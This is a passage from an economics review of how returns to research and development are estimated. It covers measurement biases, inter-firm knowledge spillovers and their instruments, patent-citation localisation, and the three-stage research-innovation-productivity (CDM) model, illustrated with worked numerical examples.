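|---|---|---|
| 98 French firms in scientific industries, 1972–77 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 110 American chemical and oil firms, 1963 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

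Correcting for double counting nearly doubles the French estimate, so the correction can matter more than most choices of statistical method. However, few company accounts contain the details it requires, and its effect varies. Cunéo and Mairesse found that double counting biased mainly their cross-section estimates, as it would if the share of researchers in each firm's workforce stayed fairly constant. In data for the 1980s, Hall and Mairesse also found a bias within firms. Schankerman's analysis shows that part of the bias can go in either direction. Treating research as a current expense understates firms' value added, and the effect on the estimates depends on how the ratio of research to output has changed.

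Hall and Mairesse found that correcting the inputs for double counting also changes the interpretation of the return from an excess return to a total one, which includes the normal payment for researchers and their equipment. Even without the correction, the return is only approximately an excess return, because its interpretation depends on how the double-counted amounts vary with research across the sample.

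### Selection

Regressions on company data describe the firms that report research and stay in business. The logarithm of research capital is undefined for firms with no research spending, so most studies drop them. If firms undertake research only when they expect unusually high returns, the estimates will be too high for companies in general. Some French studies tested this by assigning a stock of knowledge to firms that reported no research. According to Hall and colleagues, including these firms did not fundamentally change the estimated return. In a Norwegian study, Klette found that firms without research were less productive, but this alone does not show how much they would gain by starting it.

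Leaving out firms that close can bias the estimated effect of research capital on output in either direction. Suppose that expected output is 110 for firms with a lot of research capital and 100 for firms with little, that luck adds or subtracts 20 with equal probability, and that any firm below 85 closes. Unlucky firms with little research capital fall to 80 and close, so the survivors in that group average 120. Unlucky firms with a lot of research capital fall to 90 and survive, so their group still averages 110. Among the survivors, research capital appears to lower output by 10, although it raises expected output by 10.

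The bias is reversed if the research itself is risky. If firms without research always produce 100, and firms with research are equally likely to produce 80 or 140, research adds 10 on average. But when the firms that produce 80 close, the surviving firms with research all produce 140, and research appears to add 40.

Studies that require a complete record for every year are the most exposed to selection bias. Griliches and Mairesse required twelve years of data on every company and left selection for later work, but they examined mergers. About a fifth of their companies showed sudden jumps in sales, employees and plant, mostly because of mergers. When they imposed constant returns, the within-firm research elasticity for the scientific firms depended heavily on how they treated the companies with these jumps.

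| Treatment of merged firms | Research elasticity within firms |
|---|---|
| Include them unchanged | 0.11 |
| Treat each as a different firm before and after the merger | 0.05 |
| Leave them out | −0.03 |

The 20 merged firms alone had an elasticity of 0.27. Their research seemed to have been unusually effective, and Griliches and Mairesse concluded that leaving them out would bias the estimate downwards. Splitting each firm at its merger is a sensible compromise because it removes the jump but keeps the company in the sample. More generally, researchers should keep every firm for as long as its records last and jointly estimate its output and its probability of closing. A separate equation for the decision to do research, as in models that link research, innovation and productivity, can deal with firms that report no research.

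### Productivity and pricing power

Most of these studies have no data on how much a firm produces, so they measure its output as revenue divided by a price index for the whole industry. If a company charges 10 per cent more than its competitors for an identical product, its measured output is 10 per cent too high. Griliches and Mairesse assumed that price differences within an industry mostly reflected better or newer products, in which case higher revenue is a reasonable measure of higher output. But a firm may also charge more because a patent keeps its rivals out.

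To see how pricing affects the research elasticity, let P be a firm's price relative to its industry and Q the quantity it sells:

$$\log Q=\eta\log P+\varphi\log K+\text{other terms}$$

The price elasticity of demand, η, is negative. The parameter φ measures how much research capital raises sales at an unchanged price, for example by making the product more attractive. Deflated revenue is P times Q. Solving the demand equation for P and substituting gives the elasticity of revenue with respect to research capital, with labour and plant held fixed:

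$$\gamma_{\text{revenue}}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}\right)-\frac{\varphi}{\eta}$$

If η is −4, this equals 0.75γ + 0.25φ. The following examples use that value.

| Effect of research | γ | φ | Revenue elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper production only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Higher demand only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.175 |

If research lets a firm make more from the same inputs, but the firm has to cut its price to sell the extra output, revenue understates the improvement. If research has not raised the quantity the firm can make, a regression using revenue can still give an elasticity of 0.10. The revenue elasticity equals the true one in general only if a firm can sell as much as it likes at the going price, which is unlikely for a large manufacturer with patented products.

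Griliches and Mairesse used this argument to explain the low coefficient on plant in their equation without labour. If η is −4, the labour elasticity is 0.6, the plant elasticity is 0.3, and γ and φ are both 0.1, the expected coefficients are about 0.4 for plant and 0.18 for research capital. These are fairly close to their estimates of 0.43 and 0.23 for scientific firms without mergers. They considered the assumptions plausible but wanted more evidence before relying heavily on them.

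Price measurement may also help explain why most studies find higher returns to research on production methods than to research on new products. Price indices are slow to reflect improvements in quality, so they miss some of the gains from product research. New products also disrupt production at first, while staff learn unfamiliar tasks and fix faults in new equipment.

The best remedy is to collect prices for each firm, as some censuses of manufacturing do, and to estimate the demand equation alongside the production function. The economist can then separate γ from φ, although counting units still ignores differences in product quality. Measuring the private return to research, which is what it earned for the firm that paid for it, requires no correction. Higher prices and larger mark-ups are part of that return, and Hall and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to leave them out.

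## Knowledge spillovers between firms

A firm can benefit from research that someone else paid for. Its engineers may read a competitor's patents, take apart a rival's product or hire someone who worked on it. Economists call this benefit a spillover when the firm that did the research is not paid for it. Spillovers can raise the social return to research, which counts the gains to everyone, well above the private return to the firm that paid. But part of the private return may come from taking customers from rivals, which is not a gain to society.

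Company accounts do not show what a firm learned from others. Economists therefore decide in advance which other firms each firm could have learned from, add up those firms' research, and test whether the firm does better when that total grows.

### Finding a firm's technological neighbours

Jaffe (1986) introduced the usual method in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*. He described each firm by the shares of its patents that fall in each technology class, and measured the proximity of two firms by the similarity of their lists:

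$$TECH_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k T_{ik}T_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k T_{ik}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k T_{jk}^2}}$$

T is the share of a firm's patents in class k. Proximity is 1 if two firms divide their patents among the classes in the same way, and 0 if they have no patents in the same class. The following three firms are hypothetical.

| Firm | Batteries | Electric motors | Petrol engines | Research capital | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
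| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | $100m | Tools |
| B | 50% | 0 | 50% | $200m | Cars |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100% | $300m | 60% tools, 40% pumps |

A and B overlap only in batteries, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each square root in the denominator is 0.71 and their product is 0.5, so the proximity of A and B is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The proximity of B and C is 0.71, and that of A and C is 0.

The spillover pool of a firm is the research capital of all other firms, each weighted by its proximity:

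$$SPILLTECH_i=\sum_{j\neq i}TECH_{ij}K_j$$

For A this gives 0.5 × 200 + 0 × 300 = $100 million.

The result depends on how the patent office defines its classes. If batteries and electric motors were a single class, the proximity of A and B would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. The formula also rules out learning between classes, although a battery maker may well learn from engine research. A later version, the Mahalanobis measure, treats classes as partly related if they often occur together in the same firm. Because B patents in both batteries and engines, the proximity of A and C would rise from 0 to 0.22.

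Jaffe found that firms got more patents from their own research when their technological neighbours did more research. But among firms that did little research, the neighbours' research lowered profits and market value. Technological neighbours are often also competitors, so a single pool of their research combines the benefit of learning from them with the harm from competing with them.

### Neighbours and rivals

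Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by giving each firm a second pool, made up of its rivals' research. To measure how directly two firms compete, they applied the same formula to the shares of each firm's sales in different industries. In the example, A and C both sell tools and have a product-market proximity of 0.83, while A and B do not compete. A's second pool is therefore 0.83 times C's $300 million of research, or about $250 million.

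If B develops a better battery, A can use the idea in its tools without losing sales to B, so A becomes more valuable. If C develops a quieter petrol tool, A learns nothing it can use and loses customers, so A's value falls. But C's research should not affect how efficiently A produces. The theory therefore also predicts that rivals' research should lower a firm's market value without changing its productivity.

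The method works only if enough firms are close in one sense and distant in the other. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's *Supplement to "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry"* (2013) gives some examples:

| Pair | Proximity in technology | Proximity in product markets |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Apple | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| IBM and Intel | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Gillette and Valence Technologies | 0.01 | 0.33 |
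| Average pair in the sample | 0.038 | 0.015 |

Gillette owned the battery maker Duracell but did its own research mainly on razors and other personal-care products, while Valence was developing a new kind of lithium battery. The measures are incomplete. For example, a second database gives IBM and Intel a product-market closeness of 0.07 instead of 0.01, because it includes IBM subsidiaries that made chips for IBM's own computers.

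The main sample had 715 listed American companies, which did about 62 per cent of the country's industrial research in 1995. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and financial data up to 2015. Both studies used a separate constant for each year and allowed for permanent differences between firms. The table shows the elasticity of each outcome with respect to the two pools. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

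| Outcome | Neighbours' research, 2013 | Neighbours' research, 2019 | Rivals' research, 2013 | Rivals' research, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to assets | 0.381 | 0.324 | −0.083 | −0.086 |
| Citation-weighted patents | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.043* | −0.079 |
| Output, with inputs held fixed | 0.191 | 0.236 | −0.005* | −0.010* |
| Research spending relative to sales | 0.100* | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

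The 2019 estimates imply that if B's research capital grew by 10 per cent, A would produce about 2.3 per cent more from the same inputs. If C's research capital grew by 10 per cent, A's market value would fall by about 0.8 per cent and its productivity would hardly change, as the theory predicts.

The negative effect of rivals' research on patents reported in 2019 does not fit the simple theory. Lucking and colleagues suggest that a firm has less reason to patent when competitors have reduced what it can earn from its knowledge. If so, the patent equation reflects a change in how readily firms patent, as it did for semiconductors.

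### Using tax changes as instruments

A firm's neighbours may increase their research for the same reasons that the firm itself is doing well. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for changes in research spending that came from tax rules. They calculated the after-tax price of a dollar of research as

$$\frac{1-D}{1-\tau}$$

where D is the value of tax credits and allowances per dollar and τ is the corporate tax rate. Suppose the tax rate is 35 per cent and a firm can deduct all its research. Without a credit, the price is 0.65/0.65 = 1. An 8 per cent credit lowers it to 0.57/0.65, or 0.88.

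American states introduced their own research tax credits at different times and rates. California's began at 8 per cent in 1987 and had reached 15 per cent by 2000, while Michigan had none in those years. Bloom and colleagues used the addresses of inventors on patents to estimate how much of each firm's research took place in each state. The federal credit, which Congress introduced in 1981, also affected firms differently, because it covered only research above a base that depended on the firm's own history and because a company without enough taxable profit had to postpone its claim.

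The calculation then has four steps:

1. Predict each firm's research spending from its state and federal tax prices. With firm and year constants included, a 1 per cent higher price went with about 0.4 per cent less research.
2. Accumulate the predicted spending into a stock, with the usual 15 per cent depreciation.
3. Weight the predicted stocks of other firms by their proximity, once for technology and once for product markets.
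4. Use these two predicted pools as instruments for the actual ones.

If firm B's inventors work in California and firm A's work in Michigan, a higher Californian R&D tax credit encourages B's research, which enlarges the pool of outside research available to A without changing A's own tax bill. The credit would not be a valid instrument for that pool if states raised their credits in response to falling research or a weak economy. Bloom and colleagues found that neither past research spending nor income per head in a state predicted its credit rate.

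That check does not rule out bias from the internet boom, because California raised its R&D tax credit during the boom, in 1997, 1999 and 2000. Companies technologically close to Californian firms would have gained value in those years even if they had learned nothing from them, and a constant for each year removes only the gains that all firms shared.

In the update, using instruments reduced the estimated effect of neighbours' research on market value from 0.324 to 0.102. Lucking and colleagues think the higher figure may reflect good news about a technology, which raises both the market value and the research of every firm working in it. But the effect on productivity rose slightly, from 0.236 to 0.287, and the effect of rivals' research on market value barely changed.

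The instruments in the update are also less convincing than the original ones. Lucking and colleagues added up the neighbours' tax prices directly, an approach that Bloom and colleagues had considered and rejected. When a new firm enters the sample, it adds to both the pool and the sum of tax prices, even if no tax rule has changed. The average firm in the update appears for only about 15 of the 31 years, so many firms entered or left the sample. This turnover may partly explain why the instruments and the pools are so closely related.

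### From elasticities to returns

A firm's own research raises its output directly. It also takes business from rivals. Bloom and colleagues combined the two in a formula for the private return, and replaced the second with the gains to other firms in the formula for the social return:

$$\rho_{\text{private}}=\frac{Y}{K}\left(\gamma-\frac{\chi}{2}\right),\qquad \rho_{\text{social}}=\frac{Y}{K}\left(\gamma+\psi\right)$$

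Here γ is the research capital elasticity, ψ is the elasticity of output with respect to the neighbours' pool, and χ, which is negative, is the elasticity of market value with respect to the rivals' pool. Dividing χ by 2 reflects an assumption that half of the value lost to rivals comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

The social formula is simple because it treats all firms as identical. Suppose N firms have the same output Y, the same research capital K and the same proximity to one another. If one firm adds a dollar of research capital, the pool of every other firm grows by a fraction 1/((N − 1)K). Each of the others gains ψY/((N − 1)K) in output, and together they gain ψY/K.

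In the update, the median firm had $2.345 of output for each dollar of research capital, and the elasticities were 0.015 for γ, 0.231 for ψ and −0.086 for χ.

| | From the firm's own productivity | From rivals' losses | From other firms' gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private return | 3.5% | 10.1% | – | 13.6% |
| Social return | 3.5% | – | 54.2% | 57.7% |

The original study estimated a private return of 20.7 per cent and a social return of 55.0 per cent. In the newer estimates, three-quarters of what a firm earns from research comes at the expense of its rivals, while almost all of the social return goes to other firms. Lucking and colleagues argue for public support of research because the social return is about four times the private return.

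The social return is the sum of many small effects. The average technology pool was about $54 billion, compared with $579 million for the average firm's own research capital. At the average level of sales, a dollar added to the pool raised one firm's output by about 1 cent a year, while a dollar added to the firm's own research capital raised it by 6 cents. The spillover makes up most of the social return only because it reaches so many firms, so a small bias in ψ causes a large bias in the social return.

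The assumption that all firms are identical also hides differences that matter for policy. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms had a lower social return, because these firms tend to work in technological niches where few other firms work. Small firms may do better as recipients of spillovers, since Dyevre (2023) found that spillovers from public research in the United States raised productivity more at smaller firms than at larger ones.

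The estimates were fairly stable over time. Lucking and colleagues used national figures for output and research to estimate a social return of 64 per cent in 1985 and 61 per cent in 2015. The exception was the decade from 1995, when the effect of neighbours' research on market value was 48 per cent larger than in the late 1980s. They attribute the increase to investors' enthusiasm for technology companies during the internet boom.

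### The reflection problem

Firms that are close in technology face the same opportunities. When a new kind of chip makes a field more promising, companies in that field spend more on research and produce more, even if none of them learns from the others. In 1993, Charles Manski called the general difficulty of telling such explanations apart the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, without knowing how mirrors work, cannot tell whether one causes the other's movement or both respond to something else.

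Suppose there are no spillovers, but a shared opportunity raises every firm's output by 1 per cent and leads every firm to expand its research capital by 5 per cent. A regression of output on the neighbours' pool of research capital would then give an elasticity of 1/5, or 0.2, which is close to the published estimates of 0.19 and 0.24.

Controlling for the firm's own research does not solve this problem. A single firm's research also varies for reasons of its own, such as a change of management, so it is a poor indicator of the opportunity. These variations largely cancel out across a pool of hundreds of firms, which makes the pool a better indicator of the shared opportunity, and the regression attributes the opportunity's effect to the pool. Firm and year fixed effects do not help either, because opportunities change over time and differ between technologies. Both studies used the previous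 year's pool, which this year's surprises cannot affect, but an opportunity that lasts for a decade still can.

Tax-based instruments can avoid bias from shared technological opportunities, as long as the tax changes are unrelated to those opportunities. With these instruments, the market-value estimate fell by two-thirds, which suggests that shared opportunities had biased it substantially. The productivity estimate showed no such bias, but the entry of new firms may have affected that result.

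The negative effect of rivals' research on a firm's value is easier to believe. Good news shared by the firms would raise both the firm's value and its rivals' research, so it would push the estimate upwards and would not explain the negative sign.

Another approach is to model how firms or regions become connected. Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026), in *The network advantage*, related AI patenting in 26 Chinese regions between 2006 and 2020 to patenting in the regions where their scientists had co-authors. The reflection problem is especially clear here because each region's patents help to explain the others'. Strong regions also choose strong partners. Barabuffi and colleagues therefore used the differences between two regions to predict how often they would publish together. Their instrument was the number per head of universities founded before 1966 that later joined Project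 211, a national programme to build up leading universities.

The study found positive spillovers, but almost entirely in regions where privately owned companies dominated research. AI cannot have influenced where universities founded before 1966 were located, but these universities may still raise patenting by training local engineers. The result therefore depends on how well the equation's other variables capture workforce skills. The sample of 26 regions is also small for this kind of test.

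The most credible designs use a rule, such as a tax threshold, or a grant competition that changes one firm's research for reasons unrelated to its field, and then track the outcomes of neighbouring firms.

### Whether knowledge stays local

Patent citations trace learning more directly than a pool of other firms' R&D does, although patent examiners add some of the citations. If ideas travel through conversations and job changes, inventors should cite local patents unusually often. But industries also cluster geographically, so a Detroit car patent will attract many citations from Detroit even if inventors there learn nothing from their neighbours.

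Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite it. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the cited patent. After excluding citations by the same company, they found that citing patents were two to six times as likely as controls to come from the same metropolitan area, and about twice as likely to come from the same state.

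Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, objected that the patent classes used to select controls were too broad. Suppose that one city has 9 per cent of the inventors in a narrow speciality but only 3 per cent of those in the broad class that contains it. Patents that cite work in the speciality will mostly come from specialists, so about 9 per cent of them will be local even if distance has no effect on learning, compared with 3 per cent of controls drawn from the broad class. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched patents by detailed subclass, the evidence for local effects within the United States disappeared, but inventors still cited patents from their own country unusually often.

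The original team replied that subclasses were not necessarily a better guide to which inventions were alike, and that such exact matching discarded much of the sample. Very narrow controls may also remove genuine spillovers if specialists moved to a city to learn from one another.

Two later tests support some local effect. Thompson (2006) used the citations examiners added to a patent as controls for the inventor's own, because an examiner's choice should not depend on whom the inventor knows. American inventors' citations were about 25 per cent more likely than examiners' to match the inventor's state or metropolitan area. Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2014), in *Localized Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, measured distances between inventors instead of counting matches within city or state borders, and found localisation even with finely matched controls. Knowledge therefore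 seems to spread more easily over short distances, but the effect is probably much smaller than the first study implied.

Local learning may also explain less of the social return than the success of large technology centres suggests. In *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, Giroud, Liu and Mueller found that the gap between social and private returns is larger in larger clusters. They attributed this to companies that carry knowledge between their plants in different clusters, not to spillovers within each cluster.

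### Spillovers that somebody pays for

Firms also sell technology to each other. Hall and colleagues distinguish spillovers, which are unintended and unpaid, from technology transfer, which is paid for. A company whose output rises after its neighbour makes a discovery may have bought a licence to use it, but ordinary company data seldom show such deals.

Suppose B's research raises A's output by $300,000 a year, and A pays B $200,000 a year for a licence to use it. The unpaid spillover is $100,000, but an economist who measures A's output by its sales will see the full $300,000. If B also records the royalty as sales, the two firms' gains will add up to $500,000, although society has gained only $300,000. Measuring value added avoids this double counting because it subtracts A's licence payment, which leaves gains of $100,000 for A and $200,000 for B.

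Lucking and colleagues argue that their market-value estimates avoid this problem because a firm's value depends on its profits after royalties. They make the same argument for productivity if output is measured as value added. However, their productivity equation uses sales, and they use that equation to calculate the social return.

Economists have since assembled data on technology deals between listed American companies and repeated the analysis using tax changes as instruments. Accounting for these deals reduced the estimated gap between social and private returns. This somewhat weakens the case for subsidies, because firms that can charge for their discoveries already have an incentive to make them.

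Firms receive what Hall and colleagues call rent spillovers when they buy improved inputs at prices that don't fully reflect the improvement. If a chip maker doubles the speed of its chips and competition keeps the price unchanged, computer makers get more for their money and their measured productivity rises. They benefit from the chip maker's research without learning anything from it. Part of the measured gain is an error caused by price indices that take too little account of quality. Rent and knowledge spillovers are hard to separate because suppliers and customers often patent in the same classes, as Intel and IBM did.

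### How precise is the social return?

Sampling error is a minor concern. The standard error of ψ in the update is 0.021, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 67 per cent for the social return. The choice of method matters more, as the following figures show by applying the same formula to different estimates from the update. The last row assumes, hypothetically, that shared opportunities inflate the productivity estimate as much as they seem to have inflated the market value estimate.

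| Version | Social return |
|---|---|
| Standard proximity | 58% |
| Mahalanobis proximity | 67% |
| Tax instruments | 70% |
| Two-thirds of the spillover removed | 22% |

Case studies follow particular inventions and add up the gains to the inventor, its imitators and its customers, without using proximity measures. Griliches estimated a social return of 35 to 40 per cent on hybrid corn. According to Hall and colleagues, Edwin Mansfield's study of 17 industrial innovations found a median social return of 56 per cent and a median private return of 25 per cent, and a similar study of 20 innovations found 99 and 27 per cent. Case studies tend to feature inventions that succeeded, although Mansfield adjusted for failed research.

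These figures seem consistent with a social return at least twice the private one, but Hall and colleagues still describe social returns as variable and often imprecisely measured. A meta-analysis by Ugur, Churchill and Luong (2020), *What Do We Know about R&D Spillovers and Productivity?*, found that the average spillover effect was positive but smaller than most reviews had reported. Among studies with enough data to detect a modest effect, it was too small to matter in practice. The average combines many kinds of pool, some of them crude, and a badly measured pool will hide a real spillover. Even so, the meta-analysis is a reason not to treat the estimates from listed American companies as typical.

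Policy reports usually give the total benefit of a pound or dollar spent on research instead of an annual return. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) puts the social value of £1 of research at between £5 and £20. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, reports a calculation by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that gives an average benefit of $5 per dollar. They compared economic growth with total research spending, without tracing who learned from whom.

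Such totals depend on how long knowledge lasts. A dollar of research is worth ρ/(i + δ) dollars, where ρ is its gross annual return, i is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which its effect fades. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar of research with a return of 57.7 per cent is worth $11.50 if knowledge never becomes obsolete and $2.90 if it depreciates at the usual 15 per cent. Because the social depreciation rate is so uncertain, different assumptions about it could explain much of the range from £5 to £20, even among economists who agreed on the annual return.

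## Linking research, innovation and productivity in one model

A firm may earn little from its research because it discovers little, or because it fails to turn its discoveries into products that sell. Regressions of output on research capital cannot separate these explanations, and patent equations do not cover what happens after discoveries reach the market. Crépon, Duguet and Mairesse (1998), in *Research, Innovation And Productivity*, combined the two kinds of equation in one model, now usually called CDM after their initials. It became the standard framework for studying this question. Lööf, Mairesse and Mohnen (2016), in *CDM 20 Years After*, report that the paper and its successors have been cited hundreds of times.

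The data covered French manufacturing firms, most of which did no research and held no patents. For each firm, the three economists combined company accounts, a research capital stock calculated with the usual 15 per cent depreciation, a count of European patents, and survey answers on the share of sales from new products. They also had indicators of whether market demand ("demand pull") or new technical possibilities ("technology push") drove the firm's innovation.

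### The three stages

Research comes first and takes two equations, one for whether a firm does any and one for how much:

$$\text{firm } i \text{ reports research if}\quad w_i'\alpha+\varepsilon_i>c,\qquad r_i^*=z_i'\beta+e_i$$

Here w and z are lists of the firm's characteristics, α and β are the weights on them, c is a threshold, and r* is the logarithm of research per employee. The terms ε and e collect everything unobserved. A firm with unusually good ideas is likely both to do research and to do a lot of it, so the model allows ε and e to be correlated. Estimating the two equations together with this correlation corrects for selection.

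In the French data, larger firms, more diversified firms and firms with a bigger market share were more likely to do research. Among firms that did research, research capital per employee also increased with diversification and market share, but not with size.

The innovation equation then relates what the firm discovers, g, to its research:

$$g_i=\theta r_i^*+x_i'\delta+u_i$$

When patents measure innovation, the equation is a count model and g is the logarithm of the expected number of patents. The survey recorded innovative sales only in broad ranges, so the equation for that measure is an ordered probit, which estimates how likely a firm is to fall in each range. The list x includes demand pull and technology push, which can affect innovation directly as well as through research, but excludes market share and diversification.

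Finally, innovation enters the production function:

$$y_i=\pi_1k_i+\pi_2g_i+v_i$$

where y is the logarithm of output per worker and k that of physical capital per worker. A fuller version adds the skills of the workforce.

According to *R&D, innovation and firm productivity*, an online summary of the paper, the elasticity of patents with respect to research capital per employee was about 1, and that of innovative sales was about 0.43. The elasticity of productivity with respect to patents was 0.13, or 0.09 with skills included. Multiplying the two patent elasticities gives an elasticity of productivity with respect to research capital of 0.09 to 0.13, within the range of 0.05 to 0.20 that earlier cross-section studies had estimated directly. The three-stage model is therefore consistent with the older estimates, and it splits them into a roughly proportional step from research to patents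 and a much weaker step from patents to productivity.

### One firm through the model

We can compare a hypothetical pump maker that has 200 employees and a large market share with a rival that is identical except for its small share.

| Stage | Rival, predicted | Pump maker, predicted | Pump maker, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research capital per employee | €10,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Patents | 2 | 4 | 7 |
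| Output per worker | €100,000 | €106,400 | €115,000 |

The research equations predict twice as much research capital for the pump maker because of its market share. If the elasticity of patents with respect to research capital is 1, it should also have twice as many patents. If the elasticity of output per worker with respect to patents is 0.09, twice the patents should go with 6.4 per cent more output per worker. The pump maker does better than predicted at every stage because it has an exceptionally good chief engineer, who does not appear in any dataset.

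The model uses predicted rather than actual patents because factors missing from the data can affect research, patenting and output together. A good chief engineer, for example, makes the firm want more research, gets more patents out of it and also runs a better factory. A regression of actual output on actual patents would attribute her effect on output to the patents. Predicted patents exclude her effect because they depend only on recorded characteristics.

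Predictions also help with bad data. Many firms improve their products and methods without a formal research department and report zero R&D. The prediction replaces that zero with the R&D expected of a similar firm. Using predicted innovation also reduces attenuation from measurement error.

So using predictions lowers the estimates where good firms do well at everything and raises them where measurement is poor, and the net effect could be in either direction. Crépon and his co-authors found that the biases from selection and simultaneity interact, so correcting for only one of them can give misleading results. Using predictions also makes the estimates less precise, and standard errors that treat predictions as ordinary data are wrong. In *Innovation and Productivity*, a review of a decade of this work, Mairesse, Mohnen and Notten (2025) suggest bootstrapping, which means re-estimating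 the whole chain on many random resamples of the firms.

### What innovation surveys measure

The model spread because governments began to collect the data it needs. Most innovation surveys follow the *Oslo Manual*, a set of OECD and Eurostat guidelines that defines an innovation as a new or significantly improved product or process, or a new method of marketing or organisation. Europe's Community Innovation Survey asks firms whether they introduced an innovation in the past three years and what share of current sales comes from products introduced in that time.

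Hall (2011), in *Innovation and Productivity*, explains why a yes-or-no answer about whether a firm has innovated is a poor measure. Large firms have more activities, and so more chances to say yes. If a single product line has a 30 per cent chance of an innovation in three years, a firm with five independent lines has an 83 per cent chance of at least one, without being any more inventive in each. The answer also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as an innovation that creates a new industry. An American study of trade journals for 1982 found that more than 85 per cent of announced innovations were modest improvements to existing products, and fewer than 2 per cent were the first of their type.

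The share of sales from new products is better because it gives more weight to innovations that customers bought. But it does not capture cheaper ways of making existing products. It also depends on how quickly an industry replaces its products, so a clothing firm could report a very high share every year.

Both measures rely on someone in the firm remembering three years of product launches and deciding which were new. Some surveys separate products new to the market from products new only to the firm, which may be imitations, but many let respondents decide what "new" means. Questions on spending are also hard to answer, and many French firms apparently misunderstood those about innovation costs other than research. In a 2008 American survey, 66 per cent of firms that did research reported a new product, compared with 7 per cent of firms that did not. Hall suspects that some of the gap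 arose because the innovation questions came at the end of a long form mostly about research.

### France, Germany, Spain and Britain

Griffith, Huergo and colleagues (2006), in *Innovation and Productivity across Four European Countries*, estimated the same model separately for four countries, using the survey for 1998–2000 and firms with at least 20 employees. They measured innovation with the yes-or-no answers and estimated product and process innovation separately. The table shows which variables they put in each equation. Every equation also controls for the firm's industry.

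| Variable | Does research | How much | Innovation | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly abroad | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public funding | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cooperation with others | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ways of protecting inventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulation and environmental aims | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information from customers, suppliers or competitors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
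| Size | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical investment per employee | No | No | Process only | Yes |

Identification depends on variables that are included in one equation but excluded from the next. Foreign sales, public funding and cooperation serve as instruments for research in the innovation equation. Protection, regulation and sources of information do the same for innovation in the productivity equation.

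The results were similar across the four countries in the early stages of the model but very different in the last. Firms with national funding were more likely to do continuous research, by 19 percentage points in Britain and 41 in Germany, with France and Spain in between. In all four countries, firms that did more research per employee were more likely to produce each kind of innovation.

| | France | Germany | Spain | Britain |
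|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,625 | 1,123 | 3,588 | 1,904 |
| Research per employee, firms with continuous research | €6,900 | €5,200 | €4,300 | €3,600 |
| Share of sales from new products, product innovators | 16.5% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Productivity gain with product innovation | 6% | Not significant | 18% | 6% |
| Productivity gain with process innovation | 6% | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

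These gains are the estimated differences between a firm certain to innovate and one certain not to. If a Spanish firm's predicted probability of a new product rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the associated gain in the model would be only a fifth of the 18 per cent, or about 3.6 per cent.

French firms did the most research per employee but had the smallest share of sales from new products. Griffith and colleagues read this as a weakness in selling what they invent. It could also mean that French managers used a stricter standard for calling a product new, and the survey data cannot rule that out. The same doubt applies to *Innovativity* (Mohnen, Mairesse and Dagenais, 2006), which compared innovative sales in seven European countries and found large differences even after allowing for the characteristics of the firms.

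### Product and process innovation in later studies

Hall's survey covers 25 studies, 18 of them based on some version of the CDM model. For manufacturing in Western Europe, most elasticities of productivity with respect to the share of innovative sales were between 0.09 and 0.13. With an elasticity of 0.11, a firm with twice another firm's share of innovative sales would have about 8 per cent more revenue from the same inputs. The elasticities were 0.23 to 0.29 in high-technology sectors and mostly below 0.09 in services, low-technology sectors and poorer countries. Studies that used a yes-or-no measure of product innovation typically found that innovators were 5 to 10 per cent more productive, but the estimates varied widely.

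The estimated effects of process innovation were erratic, and often negative when the equation also included innovative sales. This is odd because new processes are usually meant to lower production costs. One of Hall's two explanations is that these studies measure revenue, which can fall as output rises if demand hardly responds to price. With a price elasticity of −0.5, a firm that sells 10 per cent more has to cut its price by about 17 per cent and loses about 9 per cent of its revenue. But such a firm could raise its revenue and lower its costs by charging more and making less, so few firms should stay in that position for long.

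Her other explanation, measurement error, seems more likely. Firms that introduce new products usually change their processes too, and the same variables predict both, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. When firms in a German survey reported how much their new processes had cut costs, the elasticity was 0.14 and marginally significant.

The newer studies in the 2025 review contradict much of the earlier pattern. Process innovation had the stronger link with productivity in Ireland, among small German firms, and in a group of countries across Eastern Europe and Central Asia. In South Korea and in a study of seven European countries, the coefficient on product innovation was negative. One multi-country study found that product innovation mattered more in manufacturing and process innovation more in services. Mairesse and colleagues conclude that the link between innovation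 in general and productivity is usually positive. There is no good reason to believe any particular estimate of how much product innovation contributes to that link relative to process innovation.

### Exclusions that are hard to defend

The 6.4 per cent in the pump maker's example came entirely from its market share. The model assumes that market share affects output per worker only by encouraging research, which then produces patents. But a firm that dominates its market can charge more, which raises its measured output even without a patent. A firm that is already efficient also tends to win market share. Either effect would make research look more productive than it is.

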